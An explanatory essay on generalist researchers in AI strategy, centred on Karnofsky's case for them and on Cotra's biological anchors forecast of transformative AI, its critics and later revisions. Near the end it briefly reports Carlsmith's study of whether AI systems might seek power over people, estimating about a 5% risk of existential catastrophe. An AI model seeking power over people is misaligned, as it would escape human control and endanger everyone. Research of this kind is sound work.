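# Generalist researchers in AI strategy and cause prioritization

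## The argument for giving cross-field questions to generalists

No single academic field covers the question of when transformative AI will arrive. Transformative AI means artificial intelligence that affects the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and researchers call their probability estimates of its arrival AI timelines. In *AI Timelines*, Holden Karnofsky (2021) divided the question into parts and named the subjects each part involves. Comparing AI models with human brains requires neuroscience as well as AI. Judging whether the world economy could start growing far faster than it ever has requires growth economics and economic history. Making an estimate based only on the years, researchers and money already devoted to AI requires probability and philosophy, and finding out whether people have overhyped AI before requires the history of the field. Drawing on all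 of these, Karnofsky estimated that the probability of transformative AI arriving was more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100.

A generalist researcher is someone paid to reach a best-guess answer to a question like this one, which crosses several fields, without being a specialist in most of them. (Since 2026 people in AI safety have often used "generalist" for the programme managers, organisers and founders whom *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers* (2026) describes as scarce, which is a different job.)

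Karnofsky came to the subject through charity. He co-founded GiveWell, which looks for the charities that help people most per dollar, and then Open Philanthropy, a funder that GiveWell says began as one of its projects. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and says it has directed more than $4 billion since 2014 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). A funder of this kind has to do cause prioritization, which means comparing whole problem areas to decide where money or effort does the most good. Much of its spending on AI reflects longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority.

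Comparisons on that scale depend on what Karnofsky, in *Worldview Diversification* (2016), called "very debatable, uncertain questions". For example, some people give a chicken essentially no moral weight compared with a human, while others give it at least 1–10% as much. By 2021 the debatable belief that mattered most was about AI. In an interview, *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century* (2021), he said that Open Philanthropy was committing large amounts of money and talent based on informal conversations, whiteboard sketches and stray Google Docs, none of which a sceptic could read and criticise. So it had a small team of its own carry out worldview investigations, its name for long studies of a debatable belief on which much of its spending depends.

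### The premises

The argument for giving such work to generalists draws on the 2021 essay and on Karnofsky's (2022) list of open problems, *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century*.

1. Large decisions about money and talent depend on the answers to certain questions that cross several fields.
2. No academic field, job or credential makes anyone an expert on those questions.
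3. The questions call for a best guess about a particular outcome, as an election forecast or a charity comparison does, whereas academic research mostly looks for general explanations.
4. Waiting for a field to form and reach a consensus would use up years in which action is valuable.
5. Very few people work on the questions, and an able newcomer can catch up with them quickly.

Conclusion: funders should pay able generalists to answer the questions now.

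For the first premise the best evidence is the 2022 list itself, because Karnofsky attached to each question the decision it would change. Three examples:

- **How difficult will AI alignment be?** Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend. If there were good arguments that it is very hard, funders could spend heavily on spreading those arguments and pressing developers to cooperate. If there were good arguments that it is not, they could help the countries or companies most likely to use the technology wisely to move faster.
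- **What result in alignment research would merit a $1 billion prize?** Karnofsky thought longtermist funders would be glad to pay for such a prize, once somebody had worked out what it should reward.
- **How should longtermist funders change their investments?** They held tens of billions of dollars between them. One extra percentage point of return on $10 billion is $100 million a year, or $1 billion over a decade before compounding.

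The alignment question is the strongest example, because its two possible answers imply nearly opposite uses of the same money. But the premise has weakened a little since 2022, when Karnofsky expected few well-aimed ways to spend money until somebody made progress on the list. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, which 80,000 Hours recorded in July 2025, he named 39 concrete projects that he was excited to see happening, many of them experiments that earlier AI models had been too weak to make worthwhile. (He had by then joined the AI company Anthropic, of which his wife is a co-founder and the president, so he had a large financial stake in one part of the field he was describing.) A good deal of useful work turned out to be possible without the big strategic answers, but choosing between slowing AI development and backing a favoured developer still required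 them.

### From "no experts" to "generalists"

The second premise needs qualifying, because most parts of the timelines question do have experts. AI researchers are the obvious candidates to answer the whole question, but Karnofsky gave two reasons not to rely on them alone. First, a survey of AI researchers implied roughly a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060, but a minority of respondents, who were asked with slightly different wording, gave much later dates. Karnofsky took this as a sign that the researchers were not thinking very hard about the matter. Second, he argued that building powerful AI systems is a different activity from forecasting them, and compared relying on AI researchers for forecasts to asking solar or oil companies to predict climate change.

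For timelines this seems right to me-too-obvious a point to need much defence.

The argument holds less well for cause prioritization. The Global Priorities Institute's *GPI research agenda version 2.1* treats how to do the most good with limited resources as a question that draws naturally on economics and philosophy, so academics had at least claimed the question for those fields.

Even if no expert exists on a cross-field question, generalists won't necessarily answer it well. A panel of specialists, each taking one part, might do better, as might a group of practised forecasters, or the question might be too hard for anyone. The absence of experts can show that the work is worth doing and that nobody is doing it, but judging whether any of these groups can do it requires looking at their track records.

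The third premise does not close this gap. Karnofsky likened AI forecasting to the FiveThirtyEight election model, trading in financial markets and GiveWell's research, where people who aren't professors in the relevant discipline do respectable work. AI forecasting resembles these in the kind of answer wanted, but it lacks the feedback that gives people reason to trust them. An election forecaster learns the result on a known date, a trader sees prices move every day, and GiveWell can use randomised trials. Somebody who puts 50% on transformative AI by 2060 gets nothing comparable for years. Karnofsky later described the same problem in Open Philanthropy's years of funding conceptual AI safety work, telling 80,000 Hours that "we also had no idea how our work was going".

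The fifth premise rests on two estimates. Karnofsky guessed that organisations employed fewer than 20 people in total to work full-time on questions like those on his list, not counting people working alone. He also thought that a highly talented and dedicated generalist with no background in AI or computer science could become one of the 25 most broadly knowledgeable people on alignment within a year. He meant that they would understand many competing research agendas and the arguments for them, and he was comparing them with the field as it stood in early 2022. A place in the top 25 would reflect the field's small size as much as the newcomer's ability, and someone who knew the agendas might still not be able to judge correctly between them.

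Under Karnofsky's 2022 post, a commenter called matthewp objected that useful alignment work requires an understanding of how developers make AI more capable, which would take far longer than a year to acquire. Another commenter, Mauricio, asked why Karnofsky seemed to suggest that people just start on the governance questions, when other advice told would-be researchers to work in a government or a leading AI lab first. Karnofsky agreed with Mauricio's suggestion that people can test their fit without much experience, but that experience would help them a lot in doing the work. He added that the returns to experience diminish. In his view, some experience, or at least exposure through conversations with insiders, is important, but a researcher does not necessarily need several years inside a key institution to be helpful. This answer is sensible, but it narrows the claim, because generalists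 who begin without credentials still need access to people who know how the institutions work.

The vacancy remained six months after the post appeared. In August 2022, a commenter who was considering grants for this kind of research reported meeting many people who supported others trying it but few who had put in substantial effort themselves.

### A small and insular discussion

Karnofsky anticipated a more general complaint from sceptics, who find the claims wild and the people who discuss them few, alike and cut off from everyone else. To them, it all feels like a story clever people tell themselves about their place in history. They advise waiting until hundreds or thousands of experts have criticised one another's work and reached the sort of consensus that exists on climate change. Karnofsky agreed that the discussion was too small, homogeneous and insular. He rejected only the advice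 to wait, and gave three reasons.

One reason was that time might be short. He feared that transformative AI could arrive like a slower COVID-19 pandemic with higher stakes, visible in the best analyses but unlike anything institutions regularly handle. If greenhouse gas emissions had only recently started to rise and climate science did not yet exist, it would be a very bad idea to wait decades for the science before cutting emissions. His next reason was Cunningham's Law, the internet adage that the best way to get a right answer is to post a wrong one. If there are experts with devastating rebuttals, they are more likely to speak up once the hypothesis is well known. Finally, he argued that a person who ignores every idea without a robust consensus behind it can never be early to an important one, and that some risk of self-delusion is worth accepting for the sake of "doing the right thing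 when it counts most".

The argument from time works if one already gives early arrival a real probability, and 10% would be plenty. The last reply shows only that one shouldn't dismiss a hypothesis without examining it. The same is true of many fringe ideas, so the reply depends on Karnofsky's condition that one has first looked hard for flaws. If a small group of like-minded people did the looking, the original complaint still applies. Critics inside effective altruism, the movement devoted to doing as much good as possible with limited resources, have made that complaint at length. *Doing EA Better* accused the movement of ignoring "entire disciplines with extremely relevant and valuable insights". Even *My Disagreements With "Doing EA Better"*, whose writer disliked that post "an immense amount", granted that the movement relies too much on young, inexperienced, brilliant generalists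 and should consult subject-matter experts more.

Open Philanthropy's remedy for insularity was to send its reports for outside review by specialists in the fields they drew on. Karnofsky acknowledged that some reviewers had significant disagreements, but thought none showed a report contradicting a clear consensus. How far this answers the charge of insularity depends on who the reviewers were. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* (Grilo and Holm, 2022), a deliberate search for faults, lists them. The reviewers of the work on probability and economic growth included professors of philosophy, computer science and economics at the Australian National University, Cornell and Houston. Those of the report on biological anchors, a forecast based on comparisons with the brain, included a computer scientist at Toronto. They also included a member of DeepMind's AGI safety team, a visiting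 researcher at Anthropic and a recipient of a grant for AI safety research, who may have been excellent reviewers but were hardly outsiders.

Grilo and Holm also checked the forecast against its sources. They fitted probability curves to the three reports that gave numerical dates. The curves put the chance of transformative AI at 11–42% by 2060, below Karnofsky's 50%, and at 18–80% by 2100, a range that includes his two thirds. Grilo and Holm judged his numbers reasonable, partly because the curves were less accurate for the middle years. However, many different forecasts would fall within 18–80%, and the sources themselves could be wrong.

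Grilo and Holm's complaints are more informative than their verdict. Karnofsky had defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a "qualitatively different future", a definition so loose that it would be difficult to check his prediction against events. Six of the nine main sources came from Open Philanthropy, and two of its reports had had no outside review. Grilo and Holm also found no explanation of how much weight Karnofsky gave each source. The missing explanation matters most for the case for generalists, because specialists can check the neuroscience or the economics, but only the generalist has the job of weighing them together, and readers could not see how Karnofsky had done it.

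They also worried that confident forecasts of early arrival might push developers to race and to spend less on safety. They thought Karnofsky's forecast was unlikely to do so because its median of 2060 was later than the 2055 median then given by forecasters on the website Metaculus. By the end of May 2022, the Metaculus median had moved to 2040.

The exercise was a modest success for Cunningham's Law. Grilo and Holm pointed out in an earlier draft that Karnofsky had not mentioned whether one of the reports had been reviewed, and he added a note saying that it had not. But this corrected only the documentation. The expert he hoped would come forward with a devastating critique, if there is one, had not appeared.

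### Whole questions and known questions

Karnofsky disagreed with many of his colleagues about what someone who accepts this argument should work on. Some researchers preferred what he called "bite-sized chunks", such as a single historical case study or the clarification of a term, that others could build on. He thought this reasonable, especially for practice, but favoured working directly on the question the researcher wants to answer. A researcher who does so learns to skip details that could not change the conclusion, which he considered one of the most important skills in the work. An imperfect answer to the whole question also shows others which narrower studies would be useful. His example was the biological anchors report, whose weaker parts became the subject of later reports and debates.

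With this approach, a mistake in a part the researcher treated briefly directly affects the headline number, and readers may remember that number better than the caveats. The approach therefore makes most sense when others will recheck the weak parts, which nobody can take for granted in such a small field.

Karnofsky also chose to work on known questions rather than search for "Cause X", a problem more important than any the movement works on. Many effective altruists believed that the most original thinkers should do that search. Karnofsky argued that the movement's main ideas all dated from its earliest days or before. The argument for the overwhelming importance of the far future, for instance, appeared in 2003, eight years before effective altruism had a name. He knew of no comparable discovery in over a decade, although the people who made the early ones were still looking. He also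 thought that the known questions demanded just as much creativity and might lead to new considerations.

The dry decade suggests that there may be little left to find, but it could also mean that too few people have searched. Karnofsky also argued that almost any Cause X would be easier to tackle with the help of well-aligned transformative AI, so getting through its arrival safely should come first, much as a person in mortal danger should escape before reconsidering their goals in life. This argument holds only if transformative AI is more likely than not to arrive this century, a premise he states openly and that depends on the timelines research.

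## The biological anchors forecast and how it has fared

One forecast that came out of Karnofsky's argument is now old enough to check. According to Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022), on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Open Philanthropy asked Ajeya Cotra, one of its senior researchers, in 2020 when human-level AI would arrive. Her report on transformative AI (TAI), *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), is more than 200 pages long with its appendices and combines neuroscience, evolutionary biology, machine learning and the economics of computer hardware.

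Cotra had unusually good access to specialists. She developed the report in discussion with two technical advisers, Dario Amodei (now the chief executive of Anthropic) and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. She also took figures for the brain from a colleague's study, but the conclusions were her own. The forecast is therefore a test of a well-connected generalist, which is what Karnofsky was recommending.

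### From the brain to a date

Cotra replaced the question of when transformative AI will arrive with the narrower question of when a developer could afford the computation needed to train it. She pictured a single trained model that would be transformative when run as many copies. *Grokking "Forecasting TAI with biological anchors"* (2022), a guide by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gives the main reason for focusing on computation. Many of the algorithms that made deep learning successful were decades old and worked well only once researchers had enough computing power to run them.

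Cotra measured computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic. The human brain shows that general intelligence is possible, so she asked how much computation went into "training" a brain. The question has no single answer, so she made six estimates.

Two of the anchors are based on direct counts of operations. A brain performs perhaps 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, so a lifetime of learning, taken as the first 32 years or about a billion seconds, comes to 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra raised this about a thousandfold, partly because engineered devices tend to be less efficient than natural ones. For evolution, she treated the nematode, a tiny worm, as the average ancestor. A population of about 10²¹ animals, each performing 10⁴ FLOP a second, would perform 10⁴¹ FLOP over the 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons.

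The other four start from the brain's speed. Cotra assumed that a transformative model would perform about 10¹⁶ FLOP per "subjective second", the time in which it processes as much as a person does in a second. She then used this formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the FLOP per subjective second. P is the number of parameters, the model's adjustable values, which Cotra put at about 3 × 10¹⁴. K and α (about 0.8) describe how the number of learning episodes grows with model size. H is the effective horizon length, or how long the model must act before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. H might be a second for predicting the next word and months for learning to run a long project. Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty and split it into ranges of up to about 17 minutes, up to about 12 days, and up to about 32 years. The genome comparison uses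 the same formula with a long horizon, but sets P to the number of bytes in human DNA.

Before combining the estimates, Cotra removed the possibilities that required the least compute. AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game StarCraft II, had used about 10²³ FLOP, which cost around $1 million. If that much compute were enough for transformative AI, some company would probably have built it already. The table shows Epoch AI's summary of the resulting medians alongside Cotra's weights.

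| Comparison | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime learning | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these | – | 10% |

The weights are judgements, as Cotra acknowledged. She thought it 90% likely that as much computation as evolution used, or less, would be enough with the methods of 2020. She estimated that AlphaStar's training run amounted to less than one second of evolutionary computation, which should have made it about as capable as the first jellyfish-like animals. She could see someone lowering the 90% to 75%, but not to 50% or below. She relied more on intuition to divide the weight among the lower estimates.

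Three trends then determine what a developer can afford. Cotra assumed that hardware prices would halve about every two and a half years until computation was a million times cheaper. She assumed that spending on the largest training run would grow quickly to 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy, with the Manhattan Project among the precedents for spending on that scale. She also assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years.

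For each year, the model gives the probability that the required amount is affordable. This was about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050. She thought the model was too optimistic about the next few years, when data or regulation might delay progress, and too pessimistic about the distant future, when researchers might have found another approach.

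### Which inputs were wrong

The forecast's median year is still far off, but its inputs can already be checked. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander concluded that the structure of the forecast had held up but its date had not. AI improved mainly through more computation, and progress stayed smooth enough to extrapolate. In July 2020, Cotra had also sketched a way to automate customer service by training a language model on internet text, adjusting it on transcripts of good answers, and then improving it using human ratings. Companies later built their chatbots in much the same way.

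The largest error was about algorithms. Cotra expected them to become about 30% more efficient each year, but Epoch AI has since measured about 200%, or a tripling. She had warned readers that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends." Her main source was one study of image-recognition systems, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to two or three years because researchers could aim directly at a simple benchmark but not at transforming the economy. Later research measured much faster progress on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching a 2012 image classifier was an easy task.

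A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. It assumes that effective compute, which is the computation used in training multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, had to grow by 12 orders of magnitude, from about 10²³ FLOP in 2020 to about 10³⁵. It ignores the spread of anchors, the spending cap and the early burst of investment. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, this growth takes 12 × ln 10 / ln g years. Multiplying Cotra's three trends gives a g of about 2.5.

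| Assumption | Yearly growth | Years to cross |
|---|---|---|
| As forecast | 2.5 | 30 |
| Algorithms as in Cotra's source, without her adjustment | 3.2 | 24 |
| Algorithms as later measured | 5.7 | 16 |
| Physical computation as later measured, algorithms as forecast | 4.8 | 18 |
| Both as later measured | 10.7 | 11.7 |

(Alexander gives the forecast growth as 3.6, which would mean 21.6 years. In his own breakdown, though, 3.6 is the measured growth of physical computation alone.)

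Two conclusions follow that Alexander's review does not mention. First, Cotra's adjustment to her source's estimate of algorithmic progress added about six years, but that estimate was already much too slow, so copying the specialists' number would have removed less than half of the error from algorithms. Second, physical computation matters almost as much as algorithms. Alexander credits the forecasters with coming close on spending and hardware prices, and notes that they ignored the lengthening of training runs. But small yearly shortfalls compound, and correcting them takes 12 years off the calculation. This is a little unfair to Cotra, who expected spending to rise faster before 2025 than after it.

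The measured figure is also uncertain, because researchers find it hard to separate better algorithms from better training data. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists estimates of roughly three- to fourfold improvement a year, but the gains from particular inventions look smaller. Models that use only some of their parameters at a time give perhaps a two- or threefold gain, and five other well-known changes combined give less than 1.5-fold.

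### Davidson's revision and the rerun

In 2023 Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, extended the model to include AI that speeds up AI research before it can do everything. He estimated how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate 100%. His best guess was that this would require 10,000 times more effective compute, and his model's median time for getting it was three years. According to Alexander, the change moved the median arrival date from 2053 to 2043.

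John Crox then updated Davidson's model with newer measurements in *The Takeoff Speeds Model Predicts We May Be Entering Crunch Time* (2025). The interactive version had assumed that effective compute grew about 2.5-fold a year, but Epoch AI's data implied about 12-fold. The update moved the predicted date for AI able to automate the whole economy from about 2040 to about 2030.

Alexander describes this as the result of using Epoch AI's numbers, which overstates their effect. Faster growth alone moved the date only to late 2034. The rest came from lowering the computation required for full automation from Davidson's 10³⁶ effective FLOP to 2 × 10³², which Crox inferred from an estimate that the systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. Crox rightly called this change the more debatable of the two, since nobody had measured the 2.5%. The rerun supports the claim that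 Cotra's method would have given a much earlier date with better inputs, but the 2030 date also depends on a new guess about how much computation is enough, which was the hardest part of the original problem.

### Critics of the method

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, criticized the report in 2021. He distrusted the biological comparisons and expected some new approach to make the calculation irrelevant, just as extrapolating from the engineering of 1900 would not have produced an aeroplane. He also cited "Platt's Law", the observation that forecasters always seem to place advanced AI about thirty years away. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), Karnofsky answered that the comparison with past forecasts did little to undermine this one, and that he used the report as one tool for informing timelines.

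Alexander judges that each side was partly right. No new approach has displaced the scaling of computation, so Yudkowsky's objection to Cotra's method has not come true. But Yudkowsky also argued that timelines should be shorter than Cotra's because advanced AI could arrive early through either existing methods or new ones, and his view of the timing looks much more accurate than hers.

Yudkowsky's supporters can fairly reply that since 2024 developers have gained a great deal by letting models compute for longer when they answer a question, which a forecast based on training computation leaves out. Alexander accepts that this produced a break in the trend, but considers it too small to explain an error measured in orders of magnitude. He also observes that keeping only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the result. This is less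 reassuring than it sounds, because averaging reliably cancels errors only when several methods measure the same thing with independent noise, and Cotra's anchors are rival theories. If a count of nematode neurons is irrelevant to training AI, it offsets another anchor only by luck.

The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist made the criticism that has aged best. He argued that the elaborate model depended almost entirely on Moore's Law, the long-running growth in computing power per dollar, and that many of its other inputs were rough guesses. He complained that Cotra had been honest about where her time went but had spent it on the wrong things. He mentioned the algorithmic forecast and its single main source only as an aside, but that forecast has turned out to be a better target for his criticism than Moore's Law.

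Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, identified the fault behind this. Cotra gave the required computation a wide probability distribution but entered the rates of price decline and algorithmic progress as single values. The forecast was therefore too narrow and gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast of early 2026. Using distributions for those rates would have widened it, and a formal test of which inputs mattered most might have led Cotra to re-examine the estimate of algorithmic progress. This fault would have been the easiest to fix, and fixing it did not require knowing the true rates.

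Karnofsky's main defence, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, was that the report bounds the date without pinpointing it. He agreed with most of the specific weaknesses that critics had named but still found the method useful. Training one enormous model is a brute-force route to transformative AI, so the date when someone could afford it is a soft upper limit on when transformative AI will arrive by any route. On this reading, an early arrival is largely consistent with the report. But Cotra had written that she was inclined to use the output as a rough estimate of the real date for the period 10 to 50 years ahead, and defending the method as a source of an upper limit does not defend its median as an estimate.

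In the comments on Alexander's review at Astral Codex Ten, one reader suggested that social pressure had more or less determined the forecast in advance. If the report had used a correct figure for algorithmic progress, the reader argued, some other input would have shifted until the date sounded reasonable again. The reader meant ordinary motivated reasoning, not deceit. Alexander replied that only one usable study of algorithmic progress existed, so Cotra had little room to choose. The reader answered that Cotra's later revision included about five changes that shortened the timeline, none of them a simple increase in that parameter, so she had plenty of room to adjust other inputs. Neither side can prove its case, but the exchange suggests that a funder should worry about reports whose author, employer and first audience share a sense of what sounds sensible.

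### Cotra's later forecasts

In August 2022, Cotra revised her forecast in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* to 35% by 2036 and 50% by 2040. At least one correction pointed towards later arrival. She noted that newer research had training data requirements growing in direct proportion to model size, rather than to the 0.8 power of size as in her report, which makes very large models more expensive to train.

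On 14 January 2026 Cotra published forecasts for the year. By then she worked at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. One of its measures is the time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for the software tasks that an AI system completes about half the time. The longest published time horizon was then about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat under 20 hours by December, and Cotra raised that to 24 in case progress had sped up. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was 40.

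Cotra withdrew the forecast within weeks, in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). In February, the new model Claude Opus 4.6 had reached a time horizon of about 12 hours. The estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, but the model had solved 14 of the 19 longest tasks at least some of the time. Cotra now expected more than 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still build tasks hard enough to measure it. She kept a 10% probability that AI would be doing all AI research by then without needing humans.

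In 2020 she adjusted a measured trend downwards, and her estimate proved too low. Her 2026 estimate was also too low, even though she had adjusted another measured trend upwards, and the error became clear within weeks rather than years. Her forecast dates have moved with everyone else's. In February 2026 Alexander put the range under serious discussion at the late 2020s to the 2040s, with later dates coming mostly from people who expect current methods to fail.

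### Superforecasters, experts and AI researchers

Whether 2052 was a bad forecast depends partly on what others were predicting. The best comparison comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran over four months in 2022. Its 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who had forecast short-run questions accurately in earlier tournaments, worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and competed for prizes. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports the results on AI. Epoch AI gives corresponding figures for a 2022 survey of AI researchers by the project AI Impacts.

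| Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra (2020) | 8% | 47% | 78% | 2052 |
| AI researchers in the survey (2022) | 12% | 40% | 74% | 2059 |
| Tournament experts (2022) | 3% | 46% | 85% | 2046 |
| Tournament superforecasters (2022) | 1% | 21% | 75% | 2060 |

The rows measure slightly different things. The tournament's percentages are the chances that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. Its median dates are for a system that passes four tests, including a two-hour conversation in which judges try to tell it from a human.

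If transformative AI arrives within the range now under discussion, the tournament's experts will have been closest and its superforecasters furthest away. When the institute put some of the superforecasters' predictions into Cotra's model, the median moved later, to about 2080. Their skill at forecasting elections and wars evidently did not lead them to expect fast progress in AI. Discussion did not help much either. During the tournament, the superforecasters' dates for advanced AI converged, while those of the AI specialists spread further apart.

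The superforecasters' answers were also inconsistent. In a follow-up survey, without prizes or teamwork, they gave a 3.8% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year by 2070, but only a 3% chance that it would by 2100. The experts were even less consistent, giving 16% and 10%. People who give the longer period a lower probability can't have a worked-out model of the question, whereas Cotra did have one, whatever her errors.

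These results don't divide cleanly between generalists and specialists. The surveyed AI researchers gave a later median than Cotra did, even though they answered two years after her and had more evidence of progress. Specialists have also predicted some milestones too early. AI experts in an earlier survey expected phone banking at a human standard by 2022, but Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* marked it as not yet reached when it graded the survey. The tournament's "experts" included people who study nuclear war and pandemics, and only five to nine AI specialists answered the main timelines questions. Cotra's record is one person's answer to one question, and all her dates would look better if AI progress sped up and worse if it stalled.

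The forecasts differ more clearly in what other people could do with them. Because Cotra published every input, Nostalgebraist could identify the weak one, Hobbhahn could explain why the range was too narrow, and Crox could replace the growth rates and rerun the model. A survey median has no inputs that others can replace. This advantage comes from publishing a complete model, and an AI specialist who wrote one would have had it too.

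## What employers ask generalists to do, and how the findings were used

Open Philanthropy began its worldview investigations because it had to divide a growing budget. In 2016, after discussions with technical advisers in the effective altruism movement, Karnofsky had put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. In 80,000 Hours' *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*, Cotra called that figure an important part of the case for having senior generalists give AI extra attention. The figure came up again in 2018 and early 2019, as staff had to decide which areas would get most of the increase in funding. The organisation's main funders, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, wanted to give away most of their fortune within their lifetimes. AI timelines seemed the most urgent of the factual questions that could change the staff's decision.

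By early 2021 Cotra's estimate was a 12–15% chance by 2036, close to where Karnofsky had started. The work still had value, because she could have found a much lower chance, such as 2%, and because it gave sceptics a written argument to examine. On the number that had originally justified the priority, though, it confirmed a decision Open Philanthropy had already made.

### The other investigations

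Open Philanthropy's 2024 guide to its staff's writing on AI describes four more of these studies:

- **How much computation matches a human brain?** Joe Carlsmith (2020) compared four methods of estimating it. Cotra built her anchors on his figures.
- **Could AI cause explosive economic growth?** Tom Davidson (2021) noted that the richest economies have grown by about 2% a year since 1900, and found it plausible that growth would be ten times faster by 2100. An economy growing at 2% doubles in 35 years. At 20% it doubles in less than four.
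- **What would history alone suggest about AI timelines?** Davidson (2021) set aside the technical details of AI and looked at how other technologies had developed. His method, called semi-informative priors, gave considerably later dates than Cotra's.
- **Might AI systems seek power over people?** Carlsmith thought that they might, and put the risk of an existential catastrophe from this at about 5%.

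Davidson published economists' reviews of his growth report along with his exchanges with the sceptical reviewers, so readers can see where the specialists disagreed with him. This is better evidence against the charge of insularity than a list of reviewers' names.

Open Philanthropy's investigations were also slow. A commenter in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a December 2025 discussion on the forum LessWrong, recalled that they generally took more than a year and ended with a long round of expert review. By December 2021, Davidson had a spreadsheet with the basic model for his later report on takeoff speeds. He spent the next year adding features, answering feedback and checking robustness, and published the report two months after ChatGPT came out. During that year, Open Philanthropy had a model that pointed to earlier dates, but most outsiders could not read it.

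### Cotra's account of the work

Cotra had studied electrical engineering and computer science, but told 80,000 Hours that she used no fancy mathematics in the job. In mid-2019 she began what looked like a contained task, examining an argument from Open Philanthropy's advisers. The argument was that if a model the size of a brain could be transformative, developers would be able to afford to train one within a couple of decades. She found that different advisers believed different versions of it, which implied very different amounts of computation for training. These versions became her biological anchors.

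She had an internal draft by November 2019 and gave herself until 9 March 2020 to write a public one. She then spent about six weeks stuck on a conceptual flaw. She had been asking how much computation it takes to train a transformative model, but better algorithms reduce that amount every year, so the question has no single answer. Fixing this improved the report, which appeared as a draft in September. She thought that in other cases a researcher should just call a notion fuzzy and move on, and that it was very hard to tell when to do so.

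Academics learn from their field how much work makes a publishable piece, but Cotra had no such standard. Every timelines project at Open Philanthropy grew well beyond its original plan. She learned little from some of the extra research, but she did not regret most of it, so a strict time limit would not have solved the problem.

Cotra also admitted to what she called "defensive writing". The most important part of her model, the computation that training would require with 2020 methods, was also the part she could defend least. Because she knew that machine-learning experts would read the report, she felt drawn to hardware forecasts and wrote ten pages of sound but peripheral theory. Her account partly supports Nostalgebraist's complaint that she had spent her effort in the wrong places. But the list of neglected essentials she gave in the interview centred on horizon length and omitted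 the algorithmic trend, which turned out to be the largest error.

She felt burdened by the responsibility for a single number, and coped by deciding that her job was to build a clear model that other people could put their own numbers into. This was probably healthy, and it explains why the report has been so easy to correct. It is also somewhat at odds with Karnofsky's argument that the whole reason to hire a generalist is that somebody has to make the best guess.

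Open Philanthropy had few people to share the work. It had about 45 staff, and roughly ten were generalists. Three or four people had thought seriously about timelines, and only two of them deeply. At GiveWell, by comparison, ten researchers debated each year's difficult judgements, and GiveWell listed all their answers in a spreadsheet and usually used the median. Cotra said that Open Philanthropy lacked the staff to do this, and that colleagues often did not read one another's reports.

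In *AMA*, a written question-and-answer session, Cotra (2021) guessed that most of her important mistakes came from faulty reasoning rather than missing facts. Facts about the distant future take a lot of work to collect, and developments in AI can make them obsolete within a year. The later record only partly supports her guess, because her error about algorithms came partly from a missing fact, although deciding how far to trust a single study was a matter of judgement. She also observed that people who work across many topics often specialise in a method, such as the "back of the envelope calculation".

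### Quick estimates and moral assumptions

One such calculation concerned the "last dollar". If a funder takes its best opportunities first, its last dollar does the least good, and it should fund anything today that does more good per dollar than that. To apply this rule, someone has to estimate how much good the last dollar would do.

For longtermist spending, Cotra looked for a project that could absorb billions of dollars, and chose technology for detecting and stopping new diseases. She assumed that civilisation would eventually develop this technology anyway, and that more funding would bring it forward by some months or a year. The benefit would be avoiding the risk of a civilisation-ending pandemic during that time. She estimated the cost at about $200 trillion per "world saved". At that price, $10 billion would lower the probability of catastrophe by 0.005 percentage points.

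The figure is enormous, but Cotra considered it good value because it equaled roughly 18 months of the world's output. The estimate made staff more confident that the longtermist side could use a much larger share of the money if it had to. It did not change immediate spending, because Open Philanthropy was already struggling to find enough longtermist projects worth funding.

The estimate can't determine whether it should get that share, because that is a moral question. Open Philanthropy divided its giving between a longtermist worldview and two near-termist ones, one that counted animals and one that concentrated on people. Cotra described two ways a funder can split the money: give each worldview a share that reflects how plausible it seems, or put everything on a common scale and fund whichever worldview has the most at stake. On a common scale, longtermism gets nearly all the money,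 because the future could contain so many people. The near-termist worldview that counts animals gets most of the rest, even if an animal counts for only 0.001% as much as a human. If the shares reflect plausibility, all three worldviews keep a budget. The choice between these methods therefore moves far more money than any plausible correction to the $200 trillion figure.

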